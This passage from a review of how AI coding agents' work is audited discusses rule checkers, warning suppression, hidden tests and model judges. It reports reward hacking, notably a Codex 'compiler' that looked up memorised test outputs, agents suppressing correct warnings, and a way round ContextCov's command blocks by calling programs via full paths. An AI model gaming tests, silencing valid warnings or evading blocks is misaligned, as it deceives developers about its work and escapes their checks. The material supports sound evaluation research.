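An agent could get around some of ContextCov's checks. The tool blocks a command by placing its own program of the same name where the system looks first, so calling the real program by its full path should avoid the block. Sharma presents ContextCov as protection against an agent's mistakes, not deliberate evasion.

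Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tried to compare a written rule with an enforced gate, a filter that blocked forbidden requests to a simulated web service. Agents tried to make such requests in 5 of the 90 runs with the gate, which blocked them all. Because of a scripting error, the runs with the rules file always had the gate as well, so the effect of the file alone is unknown. The study did show that reading a rule strictly can lower test scores. Codex CLI, one of the four agents tested, applied a rule about repeated requests to parts of the program that the task hadn't mentioned, and the share of hidden tests it passed fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents' pass rates barely changed.

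### Rules that do not fit the code

An accurate checker still reports false violations if its rules are wrong. Ghimire and Damian found this in November 2026 when they studied the instruction files of 3,346 open-source projects. They extracted 184 dependency rules that a program could check, from only 115 of the projects. A program could not check about half of the sentences that stated a dependency rule, in some cases because they named parts of the system that matched no folder.

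Their program reported that the code already broke 51 of the 184 rules when they were written. Human reviewers confirmed 33 of these violations. In 15 of the other 18 cases, the program checked the wrong rule because a model had mistranslated the original sentence or left out a stated exception. The program misread an import in only two cases.

Most of the 33 confirmed cases involved code that was older than the instruction file. One rule banned a data-handling package from "business code" that already imported it in 107 places. Other instruction files described packages that the team was gradually removing. Reports about the old imports are accurate, but they are not much help to an agent working on something else. An agent told to clear every finding would have to change all 107 imports, even if they were unrelated to its task.

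A rule can also become outdated. Suppose that only the folder `db` may import a database library, and a developer renames the folder to `storage` without changing the rule. The checker will then report every legitimate import in `storage` as a violation. If the rule instead forbade other code from importing `db`, the checker would report nothing, even when other code imported `storage`. Ghimire and Damian followed 44,732 references to files and folders, half of them for less than two months. During the follow-up, 1,151 became outdated, and 445 of those were still uncorrected at the end. They did not measure how often dependency rules become outdated.

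Ghimire and Damian recommend that teams mark which rules are goals and list the known exceptions, so that a checker can report only new violations. This would greatly reduce the number of reports. Their program flagged 30 of 7,480 later commits (saved sets of changes) to code that the rules covered for adding a violation. Human review confirmed only 14 of the 30, so a person would still have to check each report. *ArchGuard-APR* also recommends recording where a project's rules came from, which would help a reviewer decide whether to change the code or the rule.

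### Suppressing false alarms and silencing real ones

When a tool's warning is wrong, the right response is to leave the code alone and suppress the warning, usually with a comment that makes the tool ignore that line. An agent can use the same comment to silence a correct warning.

*CodeCureAgent* (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) describes a system that takes a warning from the analysis tool SonarQube, decides whether it is justified, and then either fixes the code or suppresses the warning. In one Java project, SonarQube reported an unused field and recommended removing it. However, code generated by the Lombok library relied on the field, so removing it would have broken the program. Missing arrows in a call graph cause the same kind of false alarm.

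The system ran on GPT-4.1 mini, which is now an old model. It processed 1,000 warnings, most of them about code quality rather than architecture, at a cost of about three cents and four minutes each. One of the researchers then checked 291 by hand:

| The system's decision | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real problem, to fix | 186 | 5 |
| False alarm, to suppress | 81 | 19 |

Nearly a fifth of the suppressions in this sample therefore silenced a warning about a real problem. The system accepts a change only if the project still builds, the warning is gone with no new ones introduced, and the tests pass. A suppression comment normally meets all three conditions, whether or not the warning was justified, because it does not change what the program does. Of the 304 suppressions among the 1,000 warnings, 303 passed.

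To tell the two kinds of suppression apart, a reviewer needs a record of the rule, the exact place and a reason specific enough to check against the code, such as "Lombok generates a constructor that uses this field" rather than just "false positive". Before deciding, CodeCureAgent has to consider whether the rule applies, whether the developer may have broken it on purpose and whether a fix would break anything, and it then records its reasons. In 11 of its 24 wrong decisions, the model contradicted information it had already collected, so a reviewer could have noticed by comparing its reasons with the code.

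A suppression can also hide more warnings than intended. One SonarQube comment hides every warning on a line, including warnings about other rules. An alternative annotation names a single rule but can cover a whole class, so it may hide violations added later. CodeCureAgent is instructed to prefer the comment. *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recommends alerting developers to the risk of unintended suppression and to suppressions that are no longer useful.

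A checker can require a written justification for each suppressed warning. According to its documentation, thai-lint's *lazy ignores linter* reports any suppression without one at the top of the file. Its message also includes an instruction to get a person's permission first. An agent could write a justification without asking, so the team needs to confirm the approval somewhere the agent can't edit.

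### One developer's experience

*Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (May 2026) describes how a developer used such checks while rebuilding an internal dashboard with AI. An agent helped write rules for the program's layers, similar to the ArchUnit rules for backends. The developer says AI removed most of the effort of learning the rule format. Agents later broke the rules a handful of times and corrected themselves when the checker reported it. The developer also had to require every new file to be in one of the planned folders, because the agent sometimes created folders that no rule covered.

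The agent could suppress some warnings if it gave a reason, and it could slightly raise limits such as the maximum function length. These exceptions were a good place to start a code review. The agent often raised the limit on branches per function, but when the developer pressed it, it suggested good ways to simplify the code instead. The message for that limit, unlike the others, lacked the instruction to raise it only as a last resort.

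This is one person's experience with one application, without a comparison. The agent followed a rule to keep functions and files short by splitting the web pages into smaller and smaller components. This had an unwanted result: data had to pass through growing chains of components, and many ended up with a long list of inputs.

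## Held-out tests and model reviewers as alternatives

The audits described so far all need people to write rules, choose entry points or sort through false alarms. Better behavioral tests might make that work unnecessary. Developers mostly care about structure because they want software that works, so if a program passes demanding tests that the agent never saw, a call graph may add little. A failed test is also stronger evidence than a missing call in the graph, because anyone can rerun the test and see the wrong result, whereas most of the asciinema functions that looked unreachable turned out to run. Where tests fall short, a language model can read the code and judge it.

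Two recent studies support this view with methods that do not depend on a call graph. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) describes how agents running on GPT-5.5 re-examined 4,487 frontier-model submissions that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks. For each submission, one agent wrote new tests from the task description and kept only those that the benchmark's reference solution passed. A second agent removed tests that demanded more than the task did. Of the submissions, 1,545 (34.4%) failed at least one of the remaining tests. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, June 2026) reports on training a model with a filter for badly specified tasks and a monitor for cheating. Across three benchmarks, the share of tasks that the model solved by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%.

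### Features tested alone and together

Hidden tests are the simplest of these alternatives. In May 2026, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured what they add on 30 systems-programming tasks. The reference solutions range from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Agents received a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which exercises one feature. The hidden tests combine features. In the SQL database task, for example, the visible tests join tables and group results separately, while a hidden test may do both in one query. The specification requires such combinations, so a program that meets it should pass both sets. The researchers calculated

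gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

The agents were Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several other models. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced the first two models. Nearly all of the agents' programs did well on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. In one comparison, the gap between Claude Code's visible and hidden scores was 43 to 48 points under all three methods the researchers used to manage its repeated attempts.

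The gap tends to be larger for larger programs. The paper reports that the 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, grows by 27 points (28 in the abstract) for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. These figures don't apply to a typical run, and length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The worst gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. Some of the individual gaps are imprecise. The SQL task, for example, has only 11 hidden tests, so a single test changes the gap by nine points.

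### Gaming or lack of skill

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap between the visible and hidden pass rates as reward hacking, because the hidden tests require nothing new. But the hidden tests are harder, so ordinary bugs can also produce a gap. Suppose each feature of a program works 90% of the time, each visible test uses one feature, and each hidden test uses three. If the failures are independent, the program passes 90% of the visible tests and 0.9³, or about 73%, of the hidden ones, which is a 17-point gap without any gaming.

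Most of the evidence points to lack of skill. Weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones, although their visible scores were about the same. The most common failure in the programs the researchers read was what they call feature isolation. An agent wrote separate code for each SQL feature, with no shared record of the columns in use, so the grouping code could not find columns that a join had added. One such program passed every visible test and 35% of the hidden ones. The researchers say this agent wasn't deliberately hacking, and they found few deliberate exploits.

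Giving the agents some combined tests to work with had mixed results. On the SQL task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could combine the features once it had tests that required this. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, so the agent there probably struggled with the programming itself.

A compiler built outside the experiment also passed more of the visible tests (97.8%) than of the hidden ones (83.3%). Claude Opus 4.6 had written its 186,000 lines under human supervision without using SpecBench, so the gap could not have come from gaming the visible tests. Nearly all of the compiler's failures were on invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that passes three values to a function that takes two. Its developers had relied on a test suite from GCC, an established compiler, and that suite contains only valid programs. The researchers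 count this as reward hacking on the GCC suite, but it could equally be an oversight. Of the 299 hidden tests, 150 also come from that suite, so the compiler would probably have done worse on entirely new ones.

A small gap isn't a sign of quality either. Some agents' C compilers did not work at all, so they failed both sets of tests and had a gap of zero.

### A compiler that looks up its answers

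One of Codex's C compilers was clearly a hack. An earlier version from the same run was a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Codex then ran the visible test programs through GCC and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. The new "compiler" recognises a test program, looks up its output and produces a program that prints it. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The software that managed the run selected it over the genuine compiler because its visible score was higher.

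In simplified form, with invented names, it works like this:

```
def main(path):
    source = read_file(path)
    output = look_up(fingerprint(source))
    write_program_that_prints(output)
```

A reachability search would pass this program because `main` calls every function in it. No-op ablation would also pass it, because emptying `look_up` would make the visible tests fail, just as emptying a function that does real work would. A structural audit could catch the hack if the developer had prescribed a parser and a code generator and the audit checked that the output depended on them, but the hidden tests caught it without this preparation.

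Yao and colleagues include a static check for memorised answers in their auditing agent's instructions. The auditing agent collects the numbers and pieces of text written into the submitted code, finds those that also occur in the tests, and considers each match. A match on 0 or on a standard error message is usually innocent, but a match on a long expected output is suspicious. The check would probably catch the lookup table if the outputs were stored as readable text, but it could miss them if the coding agent had encoded them. The researchers don't report how accurate this check is by itself.

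Another of their cases shows the problem with short values. Open Library, an online book catalogue, needed a function that reports how many reading notes it could not move because of a conflict. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a version that always reports one failure, and the official test contains exactly one conflict. The number 1 occurs in so much code that a match on it means almost nothing. New tests with more conflicts exposed the mistake. The researchers make no claim about the model's intent, partly because the task description itself refers to recording one failure.

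The comparison would find nothing in the tax shop, because the checkout page contains the rates 0.20 and 0.10, while the tests expect totals of 120, 55 and 0. The page calculates the totals correctly, but that calculation should be somewhere else.

### A correct demo beside an unused library

Hidden tests expose a lookup table, which has no answers for new inputs, but not a shortcut that works on every input. If Codex's program had called GCC at run time to compile each test program, it would almost certainly have passed the hidden tests, even though Codex would not have written a compiler. Kernel programs that leave the work to PyTorch use the same shortcut.

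The same goes for GPT's demo of the Angular table. The demo resized columns with its own code, so harder tests would only have tested that code more thoroughly.

Tests can instead use the delivered library directly, as the consumer kits did for the libraries that came without a demo. For example, one TESTJACK task was to make the music server Navidrome record which image files belong to each album, which required a new database column. GPT-5.6 Sol added the field to the program but not the column to the database. The official test passed because it checked only whether the program found the images on disk. The auditing agent's test ran Navidrome's own database update and found that the column was missing.

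Such tests catch a library that is missing or broken, but a library can work perfectly and still be unused. In the first three rows below, the demo's own code is correct:

| What the agent delivers | Hidden tests of the demo | Tests through the library's interface | Reachability from the demo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo does the work, library also works | pass | pass | library unused |
| Demo does the work, library is broken | pass | fail | library unused |
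| Demo does the work, library is missing | pass | fail | nothing to reach |
| Demo uses a library that memorised the visible tests | fail | fail on new inputs | library used |

A behavioral test can reveal that a library is unused if the tester changes the library first. In the tax shop, the tester could raise the north's rate in `tax.py` to 22% and check that a basket worth 100 now comes to 122. The facade would still charge 120. This is a variant of no-op ablation that substitutes a different value instead of an empty function. But the test, like a structural audit, requires knowing that the page is supposed to get its figures from `tax.py`.

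### When disuse matters

None of these studies measured how much harm an unused but working module does. The harm presumably depends on what the developer wanted the module for.

A developer who wants only the library and considers the demo disposable loses little if the demo doesn't use the library, provided the library passes its own tests. Without those tests, the developer loses more, because the demo provides no evidence that the library works.

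In the tax shop, the module didn't serve its purpose because the checkout page didn't use it and kept charging the old rate after the rate in the module changed. The same risk applies to any rule that is likely to change, and it is more serious for security. If a page does its own permission check, that check may be correct today, but a later repair to the shared check won't apply to that page.

For a GPU kernel, being used is the whole point. Nobody needs a fast kernel that the program never launches.

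### Hidden tests, edited files and model judges compared

Model judges could look for unused modules as well as wrong answers, if they are reliable enough. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compares them with two other ways of detecting reward hacking. The May 2026 version uses 154 hard problems from programming contests. The agents could read and edit the tests, except for up to ten per problem that the researchers held back. Nine of the problems were ambiguous, mostly because the tests rejected some correct answers. The agents in the main comparison, all since superseded, were Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

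Across the three agents, 14 answers passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven were hacks, and three were heuristics, meaning shortcuts that work on many inputs but don't solve the problem in general. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Hidden tests also missed some heuristics. On the unambiguous problems, Claude wrote six heuristics that passed the visible tests, and three of them also passed the hidden tests.

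On the unambiguous problems, a check for changes to the test files flagged only Gemini, which deleted the test script in five runs and modified it in one. Its solutions in all six runs were correct. It deleted the script after the tests had passed, apparently to tidy up.

A model judge read the problem and the final code, but not the tests. GPT-5 judged 308 answers by Codex and Claude, 12 of which were hacks. It wrongly flagged three answers and missed two hacks. Both missed hacks were on an ambiguous problem with a faulty test. It missed none on the unambiguous problems, but those had only four hacks. People checked only the answers that some method had flagged, so there may be hacks that every method missed.

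Gabor and colleagues conclude that model judges work very well on these problems and that hidden tests add little, but they expect judges to do worse on larger codebases. A contest answer is one short file, so the judge sees all of the code. To find an unused module in a repository, a judge has to read the module and every place that might call it. The small models that judged architectural decisions from five fragments of code could not have done this.

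A model's verdict is easier to trust if it comes with a failing test, as in TESTJACK. That method costs more, about $9 per submission for the full audit on three of the benchmarks. A cheaper version audited a few submissions per task and reused the resulting tests on the others. It cost 85% less and found 72% of the failures the full audit found, but only 49% of its rejections matched the full audit's. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to task descriptions that left some behavior unspecified.

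The method also has two limits that matter for facades. It needs a reference solution to check each new test against, and a new project doesn't have one. It also rejects a submission only when the submission fails a test, so a page with its own correct tax calculation would pass. The instructions do tell the auditing agent to list every function and option that the task names, confirm that each exists and works, and find new code that the tests never run. A careful model reviewer therefore does part of a structural audit, but these instructions don't require it to check that the requested parts use one another.

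### Requiring two kinds of evidence

Static checks and tests can also confirm each other. In September 2026, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied how hacks spread from one coding agent to others. They needed a reliable way to count them, so they labeled a submission a confirmed hack only if it met three conditions:

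1. A static detector finds one of three known tricks for making a wrong answer count as a pass.
2. The submission passes the default tests.
3. It fails a stricter evaluator, which runs the solution separately on the same inputs and compares the answers itself.

The detector alone would produce false positives, because the suspicious code might never run, or the solution might be correct without it. The stricter evaluator alone would too, because a submission can fail it for unrelated reasons. The researchers inspected 400 randomly chosen confirmed hacks, and all were real. This puts the share of wrong labels below 1% at the 95% confidence level, at least for the two tricks they sampled.

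The tradeoff is more false negatives, because the detector recognizes only three tricks. It doesn't detect hard-coded answers, which can also pass the stricter evaluator because that evaluator uses the same inputs. Hu and colleagues found that two of the models they trained hard-coded answers.

The criterion would never confirm a facade with a correct demo, because the demo would pass the stricter evaluator, so the behavioral half has to change for facades. An auditor could empty the module and confirm a facade if the tests still pass and the static check finds no use of the module. Ma and colleagues confirmed their 12 cases of dead library code this way. Like their reference count, the combined check would miss a module that the demo imports but never uses.

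Hu and colleagues also tested models as gatekeepers that accept or reject each submission. The gatekeepers blocked most hacks, but even those that blocked almost all of them rejected some genuine solutions. Most gatekeepers accepted more hacks when told the submission had passed the default tests. It is therefore better to get a model's verdict before giving it the test results.

### Building real software

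Real use can reveal gaps that both tests and reviewers miss. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, September 2026) describes how agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote ten Linux utilities from their manuals. The agents wrote their own tests, and separate agents audited the finished programs. When tested with random inputs, a standard way to provoke crashes and hangs, the new programs were typically at least as reliable as the human-written ones.

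One of the ten was `make`, which runs the steps needed to build a program from source code. The agents' version had about 14,000 lines. It passed all the agents' own tests and went through more than 20 audits, but at first it could build little more than a simple C program. The researchers then used it to build the Linux kernel in three configurations, along with 17 other packages, including PostgreSQL and FFmpeg. These builds exposed several missing or incomplete features, which took about another week to fix.

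The builds were a good test because their developers had written them for other purposes, so they did not depend on the agents' reading of the manual. A new library has no independently written projects that use it yet. Even for `make`, a successful build shows only that the program works, and would not reveal an unused module inside it.

The auditing agents flagged correct code and missed real defects. One audit of `grep`, a text-search program, objected to its correct handling of a negative limit on the number of matches. An agent changed the code, and the next audit led to the change's reversal. Four audits, the agents' tests and the original project's tests all failed to detect a missing option in the same program.

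`less`, which displays text one screen at a time, had a fault closer to a facade. The program accepted and stored values for eleven options but never used them. The fault remained after four rounds of audits, and 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed. Some tests checked only that the program accepted an option. A static check for values that are stored but never read would probably have found the fault. A reachability search would not have, because the code that parses the options runs every time.
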